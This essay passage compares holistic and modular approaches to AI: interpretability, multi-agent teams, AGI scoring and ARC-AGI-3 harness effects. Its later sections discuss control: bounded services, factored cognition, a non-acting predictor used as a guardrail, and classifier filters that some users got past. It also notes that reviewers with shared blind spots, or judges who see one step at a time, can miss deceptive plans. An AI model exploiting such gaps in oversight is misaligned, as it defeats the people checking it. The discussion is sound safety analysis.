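Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work on neurons, features and circuits have produced little practical insight. They see trained networks as complex systems whose behaviour emerges from a great many interactions, so they doubt that people can reduce that behaviour to a short account of mechanisms. They think researchers have been looking at the wrong level, and recommend starting with representations spread across the network.

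*Representation engineering* can be quite simple. To study honesty, a researcher records the network's activity on honest and dishonest statements and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, v. The researcher can then estimate how honest a new statement is by how far the network's activity on it lies along v, or try to make the network more honest by adding some multiple of v to its activity. The researcher doesn't need to know which neurons or circuits produce the difference.

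Scientists often study complex systems at a high level, but even a good high-level theory may need parts. Weather forecasting programs, for example, divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate what passes between neighbouring ones, rather than tracking molecules. A direction for honesty is also a kind of part, though researchers identify it by its relation to the whole model's behaviour. It can mislead them if the honest examples are also more polite, because the direction may then measure politeness, just as some of the chip's transistors seemed to respond to brightness.

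*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on two of Google's open Gemma models. Simple directions found by comparing averages were among the best at detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on detection. But an ordinary written instruction was better at changing what a model wrote than any method that altered its internal activity.

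### Which kinds of isolation worked?

Most of the misleading results came from removing a part and assuming its function was whatever stopped working. That inference is unsafe even on a chip made of well-defined modules. In language models, it is also unsafe to assume that a part does little because removing it has little effect, since the part can still contribute a lot when present. The separation of language from reasoning is much better supported because the evidence doesn't come from removal alone. Abilities survived very large brain injuries, and scans of uninjured people showed a similar division.

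Most of these cases support only a weak version of the distortion claim. In the damaged networks and language models, the surviving parts kept their weights but behaved differently because their inputs had changed, so restoring the inputs would restore the behaviour. Thompson's circuit is the exception, because its parts interacted in ways the diagram left out. Brains are harder to judge because the surviving tissue can change as a patient recovers.

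A part can sometimes work while the rest of the system is held fixed, particularly if the system was trained for this. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. These sets were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. One set, which determines whether a quotation in program code should end with a single or a double mark, was small enough to explain step by step. The researchers estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones with the same ability.

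## Have large trained models settled the argument?

Engineers accept networks that are hard to separate into parts because, on many tasks, these networks outperform the separately built components they replaced. Speech recognition is a good example of this change because engineers replaced its components one stage at a time.

### From a pipeline to a single network

For decades a speech recogniser was a chain of parts. The first part cut a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers. An *acoustic model* estimated how well each slice matched each speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary, largely written by hand, listed the sounds in every word, and a *language model* estimated how likely any sequence of words was in the first place. The recogniser then looked for the words W that gave the highest value of

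P(recording | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and dictionary supplied the first factor, and the language model supplied the second. Suppose the sounds fit "wreck a nice beach" better than "recognise speech" by 3 to 2, but the language model gives "recognise speech" 100 times the probability. Multiplying the two factors favours "recognise speech" by 200 to 3.

Dividing a speech recogniser into parts was sensible, and separate groups could improve separate parts. The weakness was that engineers trained each part on its own target. They scored the acoustic model on whether it labelled sounds correctly, even when a label didn't affect any word. If the dictionary gave "probably" three syllables and most speakers said "probly", the acoustic model could label every sound correctly and the recogniser could still miss the word until somebody edited the dictionary.

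Some recognisers had used small neural networks as the acoustic model since about 1990. Around 2010 researchers began switching to much deeper networks, which soon became standard, but left the other stages unchanged. Combining the stages required a different training method, which Alex Graves and colleagues had published in 2006. Their network outputs either a letter or a blank for each slice of audio, and a fixed rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With four slices, there are seven ways to produce "cat": ccat, caat, catt, -cat, c-at, ca-t and cat-. Training raises the total probability of all seven, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. Spelling errors lead to adjustments in every layer, including those nearest the sound.

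Baidu's Deep Speech used this method in 2014 without a pronunciation dictionary, though it still relied on a separate language model. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) is a single network that transcribes speech in many languages, identifies the language and translates into English. Its input is still a hand-designed breakdown of the sound into frequencies.

One kind of network then took over tasks from many subfields. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer trained only to predict the next piece of text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Another Google team cut images into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words, and it recognised objects very well. Groups that had spent years on separate methods for translation, summarising and answering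 questions were soon adapting the same few models.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, thinks this pattern is general. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build what they know about the problem into their methods, which helps at first and is personally satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a method that can use much more computing power overtakes theirs. He names two such methods, search and learning.

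He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as though their computing power were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. If that knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and a given budget buys twice as much computing every two years (both numbers are invented), a program without it catches up in a little under seven years. That is longer than most research projects but much shorter than a career, which would explain why researchers keep building in knowledge and later regretting it.

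Sutton's objection to built-in human knowledge is a strong argument against pipelines, because people use such knowledge to choose every boundary between stages. For example, somebody decided that the acoustic model should pass on speech sounds. But the objection also applies to many holistic designs, which contain a lot of built-in knowledge. MicroPsi's emotional settings and Soar's decision cycle both come from theories of how minds work, and Sutton thinks that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. Thórisson's AERA, which starts from a small seed and builds its own models, is closer to his advice, as is a machine with a thousand modules if it found those modules through learning.

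Sutton's examples also rely on more human knowledge than he suggests. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but it judged chess positions by scoring thousands of features that its makers had chosen with help from grandmasters. The vision networks he praises build in *convolution*, which applies the same small pattern detector at every point in an image. Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting, among other things, that people had designed convolution to cope with objects that move around the picture. Transformers later succeeded on images with much less of this structure built in, which supports Sutton. However, they needed a very large number of images, so his advice is less useful where data are scarce.

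### Do the models support the success claim?

Large trained models are the best evidence for the success claim. End-to-end training has produced the most general programs so far, and nobody has built anything comparable by perfecting a parser, a dictionary and a reasoner and then joining them.

Large trained models don't much resemble what most holists asked for. Nobody designed them from a theory of the whole mind. Language models became useful without the analysis of mental functions that Bach called for, or the built-in attention and sense of time that Thórisson and Nivel wanted. A transformer's "attention" is a different mechanism, which doesn't put urgent tasks ahead of routine ones. Most models also stop changing their weights once training ends, so they still largely lack the system-wide learning that Thórisson and Nivel considered essential.

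The early models were not complete agents either. Much of their training was on text alone, and people had already done the seeing, sorting and summarising needed to write it. Brooks complained that MYCIN relied on a doctor for this kind of work. His complaint also applies to these models, although a model trained on a large part of the internet has far more to draw on than a few typed facts.

The models aren't trained entirely end to end, either. A separate program, which engineers usually fix before training begins, cuts text into pieces called *tokens*. Training has stages with different goals, such as predicting text, imitating good answers and earning rewards. Developers also gave some language models the ability to process images by attaching a separate image network. LLaVA, from 2023, combined an image network and a language model that other groups had trained separately. A single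 table of weights connected them by converting the image network's output into the form the language model uses for words. LLaVA's developers first trained only that table, then trained the table and the language model together. The combined model could answer questions about photographs.

Thórisson and Nivel predicted that joining hand-made modules like LEGO would make no progress. LLaVA doesn't refute that prediction, because its modules were not hand-made. But LLaVA is hard to reconcile with the idea that vision developed on its own is of little use to a mind developed on its own. The large models best support a preference for learned connections over designed ones. That is narrower than the success claim, because a learned connection can join two separate parts just as well as it can run through one network.

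### Parts inside the models and around them

Many of the largest models now use only some of the network at a time. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, several small networks called experts sit side by side, and a *router* scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the layer uses two experts, its output is

g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the input, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts' outputs, and the weights g₁ and g₂ add up to 1. With router scores of 2 and 1, the usual formula gives e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, for the first weight and 0.27 for the second. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters do any work on a given token.

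The name "expert" is misleading, because Mistral's researchers looked for experts that specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, for instance by sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Training adjusts the router and all the experts together, so nobody chooses what each expert does, and an expert is not a faculty that anyone could study on its own. Dividing the model into experts saves computing but provides very little evidence about whether thought comes in parts.

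The parts that engineers add outside the network are closer to traditional modules. A model may have a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs code, and files for notes. The model exchanges text with them, so people can read what passes between them. Nilsson expected something like this in 1995, when he wrote that general programs would use specialised ones as tools.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants more division than this, and wants it to be central to the design. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, published while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes separate modules for perception, prediction, cost, action and short-term memory. The perception module estimates the current state of the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the *world model* predicts their results. The cost module turns the predicted states into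 a single number for how bad they are. The actor revises the sequence to lower that number, carries out the first action or two, and plans again. If a robot plans a push that would send a plate off a table, the world model can predict the fall and the cost module can score it as bad before the robot moves.

The interfaces are unusual because almost all the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in one module's output would alter the final cost. Engineers can therefore assign each module's job by hand and still let training adjust what passes between the modules. LeCun also includes a *configurator*, which adjusts all the other modules to suit the task. This is a transversal function in Thórisson and Nivel's sense, and he says less about how to train it than about how to train any other part.

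Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, shows that one part of LeCun's design, a separate world model, can be useful, which even his critics would probably accept. The model learned to predict video by training on more than a million hours of footage. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories that were new to it. But people supplied its goals as pictures, and it had no configurator, so it did not test the rest of the design.

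### When does a team beat one agent?

Companies have also started dividing work among several copies of a language model, each running as an *agent* that takes actions and reads the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that hands out subtasks and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between members.

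The study first appeared in December 2025 and has since grown to 260 combinations of model, team and task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the arrangements had the same tools and prompts and about the same computing budget. The next table gives the single agent's average success rate and the percentage change relative to that rate for the best and worst teams. For example, +81% for finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

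| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, a figure that describes none of the tasks.

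Records of individual runs help to explain the spread. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. In finance, an agent working alone searched the news, company filings and other sources in turn, and its research was shallow and too narrow. A team assigned news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

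In Simon's terms, the finance question is nearly decomposable, because an analyst can study filings in detail and pass on a short summary. But each step in the crafting task depends on the exact state the previous step left. Kim and colleagues call the overhead of splitting such work a "coordination tax". Whatever one agent knows has to fit into a message before another can use it. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, and centralised teams averaged 27.7. Both had about 4,800 tokens, or roughly 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team.

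The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task. It held for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and task in two sets of tests added later, on fixing software and command-line work. I would still treat the number as rough, because it comes from a statistical term for how the single agent's score interacts with the number of agents. Kim and colleagues demote that term to a "directional pattern" once they allow for having only six kinds of task. The effect that remains after that adjustment is that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, which is a different and much less surprising finding. The study's table also includes an exception to the rule, as decentralised teams gained slightly on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

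In the same study, independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, which is an estimate of extra work based on the records of each run. The share of tasks they failed rose much less, from 53% to 63%, or about 1.2 times.

Equal budgets are what make the comparison informative. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that many reported gains from teamwork may come only from spending more, and they propose a ratio to separate the two:

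Γ = team's performance ÷ best single agent's performance on the same budget

For centralised teams in the table's data, Γ is about 1.8 in finance and 0.5 in Minecraft. The finance figure is probably too high, because Fan and colleagues ask for the best result a single agent could achieve, and Kim and colleagues didn't tune their prompts for each model. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a team finishes sooner or can take on a job too big for one agent's memory, which is a common reason for using one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in larger teams building web applications, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

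These experiments provide evidence about dividing tasks. Each team member is a copy of a whole trained model, so none of the experiments separates vision from memory or planning from language.

### Scoring abilities one at a time

People who test the models have to choose between measuring separate abilities and measuring whole tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures separate abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how scores on different tests correlate. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score.

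| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old by now, and their scores on individual abilities are more interesting than their totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that no healthy adult has. Thórisson and Nivel would have predicted this gap in a system without learning built into it.

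Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities are "deeply interdependent" and that understanding a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a very long record of the conversation, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They think such workarounds give a brittle illusion of generality, and a test of whole tasks wouldn't expose them while they worked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a related gap in the definition, which doesn't settle whether it is enough for a system to perform when somebody prompts it.

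Adding up the scores involves an assumption about how the abilities combine. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. He instead uses a range of averages that are increasingly harsh on low scores. For two abilities at 100% and 25%, the ordinary average is 62.5%, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 50%, and the harmonic mean is 40%. Averaging the results across the range from ordinary to harmonic, he gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

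The objection is sound, but the new numbers are unreliable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would have given the same model about 39%. Neither he nor Hendrycks has measured how much a missing memory harms the other abilities. Whether a plain average or a geometric mean is right probably depends on the job. A plain average treats the abilities as an aggregative system, like Bechtel and Richardson's herd, while a geometric mean treats them more like the household robot's stages, where one failure ruins the job.

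Google DeepMind tries to keep both kinds of test in its framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, to measure how well a system combines the others. Each score is the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

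Unlike the Newell test, which graded theories on their explanations, this framework grades performance and ignores how a system achieves it. It is still mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and the paper reports a lack of good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some. Attention and learning are among the functions that Thórisson and Nivel call transversal, which may explain why people have found them hard to test alone.

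Burnell and colleagues don't think that scores for faculties can replace tests of the work a system will do. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because the model inside may not be separable from the rest. They admit that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

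### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large this effect can be. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring used at the launch in March 2026. For each level, the system earns (human actions ÷ its own actions)², capped at 1. If a good human player needs 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores 1%. Every leading model scored below 1% overall.

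A model can't play a game without a *harness*, the software that shows it the screen, keeps a record and passes on its moves. ARC Prize gave all the models the same plain harness, because a specially written one can contain its programmer's understanding of the game. For example, The Decoder reports that with a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

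But even a plain harness affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor performance of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to two features of the official software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

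OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games it keeps private, varying how much reasoning the model did before each move. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records.

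| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depends on both the model's reasoning and the harness, and the table gives no single way to divide the success between them. The score rises by 63.4 points from the lowest reasoning setting with the Standard harness to the highest with the adapter. If the tester turns up the reasoning first, reasoning accounts for 27.5 of those points and the harness for 35.9. If the tester changes the harness first, reasoning accounts for 1.9 and the harness for 61.5. The two splits differ partly because scores can't go above 100%.

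Each side of the dispute can use this result. OpenAI trained its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them without an input they normally have, which fits the weak version of the distortion claim. Yet a fairly simple memory arrangement outside the network restored the performance, with no change to the model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably count that arrangement as a contortion. It is enough for a game that ends the same day, but this doesn't show whether it would be enough for remembering a colleague's instructions the next month.

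Comparisons between models now need care. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Outside companies can normally run only the public games, so these two scores may not cover the same games.

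ARC Prize says it will publish results for both harnesses from now on. It calls Astra's performance a step change but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

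## Which approach gives machines that are easier to control?

A machine's mistakes do less harm in a game with fixed rules than in a kitchen. The control claim is that holistic programmes are more likely than decomposed ones to produce controllable machines, meaning machines whose behaviour people can predict well enough to rely on, and which people can correct or stop before they do harm.

The argument for the holistic approach is that interactions between parts can produce dangerous behaviour even when each part works as its makers intended. Testing the parts separately doesn't reveal that behaviour, so on this view designers who want a safe machine have to work with the whole machine.

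Even if both premises are true, this conclusion is weaker than the control claim, because designers can also analyse and test the whole of a machine made from a hundred separate modules. The control claim also requires that machines from holistic programmes contain fewer dangerous interactions or make them easier to find, and its supporters have said much less about this premise.

### A robot that has to put down the iron

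Thórisson and Nivel thought a household robot without system-wide attention and learning would be dangerous mainly because something unplanned could force it to switch jobs. Suppose the robot is ironing when a toddler falls over in the next room. The ironing module passed its tests because it never holds the iron still on a shirt for more than two seconds. The helping module passed because it reaches a fallen person quickly. When the helping module takes over, the robot hurries off and leaves the hot iron on the shirt. The modules were tested separately, so no test covered leaving the ironing to help someone. A robot whose attention covered both jobs could put the iron on its stand first.

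Simple safeguards need no attention or learning. An iron that switches itself off would deal with this case, and motors that stop on contact with a person would deal with many others. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the similar example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Such systems also need a way to determine which rule applies.

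The warning also covers only part of control. Good attention would help the robot notice the toddler, but it wouldn't make the robot obey its owner. And a robot that keeps learning may behave differently in June than it did when its makers tested it in January.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, offers better evidence for the premise about interactions. She argues that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specification, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. A car's brakes can work perfectly and still not prevent a collision if the driver brakes too late.

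Leveson distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from *component interaction accidents*, in which every component, including people and offices, may be working. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had left early to keep to the schedule, and the captain had no indicator light for them. The crew had also lowered the bow by filling its ballast tanks, because the loading ramp at Zeebrugge didn't suit the ship. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. Separate groups had planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable without knowing how their decisions would combine.

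This is an argument against dividing the work carelessly, however the machine is structured. A company could build a robot as one trained network and still have one office write its instructions, another choose its motors and a third promise customers that it can work around children.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact from the surface. Its engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software read the sensors 100 times a second. To guard against stray signals, the software accepted a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row.

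The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal contact. A false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings, and many lasted that long in ground tests. The software then stored the result and didn't clear it.

| Moment in the descent | Sensor | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 metres | Brief false signal | Stores a touchdown for that leg |
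| Check at 40 metres, about a minute later | No signal | Marks the sensor as healthy |
| Shutdown enabled immediately afterwards | No signal | Finds the stored touchdown and stops the engines |

Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, says that the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped. Gravity on Mars adds about 3.7 metres per second every second, so after another 40 metres the speed would be

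√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4, so the lander would have hit the ground with about 84 times the energy it was built to absorb in a normal landing.

Casani chaired the board that investigated the loss for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. The board had to infer the cause from tests and code because the lander couldn't send data during its descent. The project had left out that capability to save money. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) finds little doubt that the engines stopped too early, but it can't exclude other causes.

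Leveson says that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. That is true of the software's own requirements, but the requirements for the whole spacecraft also said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. Engineers left that sentence out when they wrote the more detailed software requirements, which is partly why the software met them.

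Better tests of the software alone might have caught the error if its requirements had mentioned the false signals. A test of the whole lander in June 1998 also missed it. Engineers unfolded the legs while the touchdown software was running, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly, so the software detected nothing. They fixed the wiring and checked it by pressing on the footpads by hand, but did not unfold the legs again. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature shutdown among the possible failures, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

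If the board was right about the cause, the loss therefore supports the premise about interactions well. It supports only a weaker version of the premise about tests, which is that tests of parts will miss any interaction nobody has included in them.

The case also offers some evidence for the decomposed approach. The error came to light when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway. Investigators could then trace six named variables through the program, and adding one line to clear the stored touchdown signal fixed the fault. If one large trained network had stopped the engines, investigators would have had only its inputs, its outputs and a very long list of weights to examine.

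### Bounded services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that discussions of advanced AI had focused too much on controlling a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that very capable AI could take the form of many services, some of which develop new services. People could then get almost any task done without building one agent that pursues its own goals across all of them. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

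*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. A development service trains the program, and a separate service tests it on cases with known diagnoses. The hospital then decides whether to use it. The finished program receives a scan and has a minute to return a report. It can't order drugs or edit patients' records because nobody has connected it to a system that does either.

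The program's makers may not understand how it reads a scan. Drexler thinks that opaque methods are compatible with control if people restrict the information and resources that pass into and out of a system. His example of a safe but potentially superhuman service is translation. A translation system might need to know a great deal about the world, but it only has to produce translations. He also considers end-to-end training compatible with services, because he divides the work by task and doesn't need to separate vision from memory inside each system.

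He also separates learning from competence. A hospital can train a program, stop its learning, test it, and then run exactly the program it tested. Thórisson and Nivel's robot has to learn across its whole system while it works, so its test results go out of date. The two programmes disagree most sharply here, because the holistic one treats continuous learning as a condition for safety and the decomposed one can do without it after delivery. Cody and colleagues would object that the hospital's surroundings keep changing even if the program doesn't. They want engineers to keep working on an intelligent system throughout its use instead of delivering it and waiting for the next version.

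Separate services can also check one another's work. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of dangerous plans, all three miss those plans every time, and about 50 times as many get through. This is a serious problem if the reviewers are copies of one model or learned from much the same data. The Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996, had a main guidance computer and a backup running the same software. Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both shut down, as designed, when they encountered the same unexpected value.

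Drexler claims only that the services model mitigates the difficulty of controlling general agents. He says that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need more study. He presents the model as mostly a description of AI development and only partly a recommendation. The description fits the specialised systems of 2019 better than the general models that companies now run as agents, but this doesn't weaken the recommendation.

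### Answering a large question in small pieces

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied *factored cognition*, a way to make reasoning easier to check. People or programs split a hard question into smaller ones, and each worker answers one of these without seeing the rest of the problem. Anyone who doubts the final answer can read the intermediate questions and answers to find the step that went wrong.

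Ought tried this with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues published in 2020. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Together, the participants could detect some of the bad arguments, because arguments for false claims often contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. For example, if each participant wrongly rejected a sound step one time in five, a sound four-step argument would be accepted only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

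A judge who sees only one step may also miss a deception that depends on the whole. For example, a quotation can be accurate and relevant but still misrepresent a review that goes on to say the opposite. The distortion claim applies to checking in this case, because a judge may assess a step differently alone than in context.

Ought later used language models as the workers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Justin Reppert and colleagues describe building programs from many model calls, finding the step that caused each failure, and improving that step or dividing it further. The table compares the refined programs with ones divided into fewer steps.

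| Task | Less divided | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants followed a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Ought's gains in accuracy show that readable steps help people repair a program. Some of the gains may come from the amount of work the researchers put into the refined versions, rather than from dividing the task into steps. The tasks were also cooperative, and Ought didn't test whether readers could catch a model that was trying to mislead them, which is the case that matters most for control.

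### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate understanding from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), he and his colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and propose a "Scientist AI" that has only the intelligence. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

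A person could consult such a system directly, or use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail would take every plausible theory into account:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a laboratory agent is about to mix two chemicals. One theory has a probability of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance of an explosion. Another has a probability of 10% and gives a 50% chance. The overall chance of an explosion is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the chance at 0.1% and let the agent continue.

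The proposal differs from most decomposed programmes because each part might be a large network trained as a whole. It divides the machine between prediction and action, and people would control which predictions are acted on. Somebody could easily remove that boundary and turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to make money and having a program carry out each answer. The guardrail would still have to recognise harm from a long series of individually harmless actions. Bengio and his colleagues presented a research plan rather than a finished system, so nobody could yet say how accurate the system's probabilities would be in the unfamiliar situations where people would need them most.

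More limited guardrails already exist. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes separate filters that read the text going into and coming out of a Claude model. In an automated test, attempts to get forbidden information succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. This is fairly direct evidence that a separate part can make a large trained model easier to control, though some people still got past the filters in a public contest. The evidence concerns one kind of misuse by users, and the filters had a much simpler job than judging the consequences of every action an agent might take.

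### Bounded parts that nobody designed to meet

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. He followed the prices for several days and concluded that both sellers were probably using automatic rules. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's, perhaps because it didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order.

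Either rule gives a sensible price when the competitor's price is fixed. When each rule responds to the other once a day, both prices are multiplied daily by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

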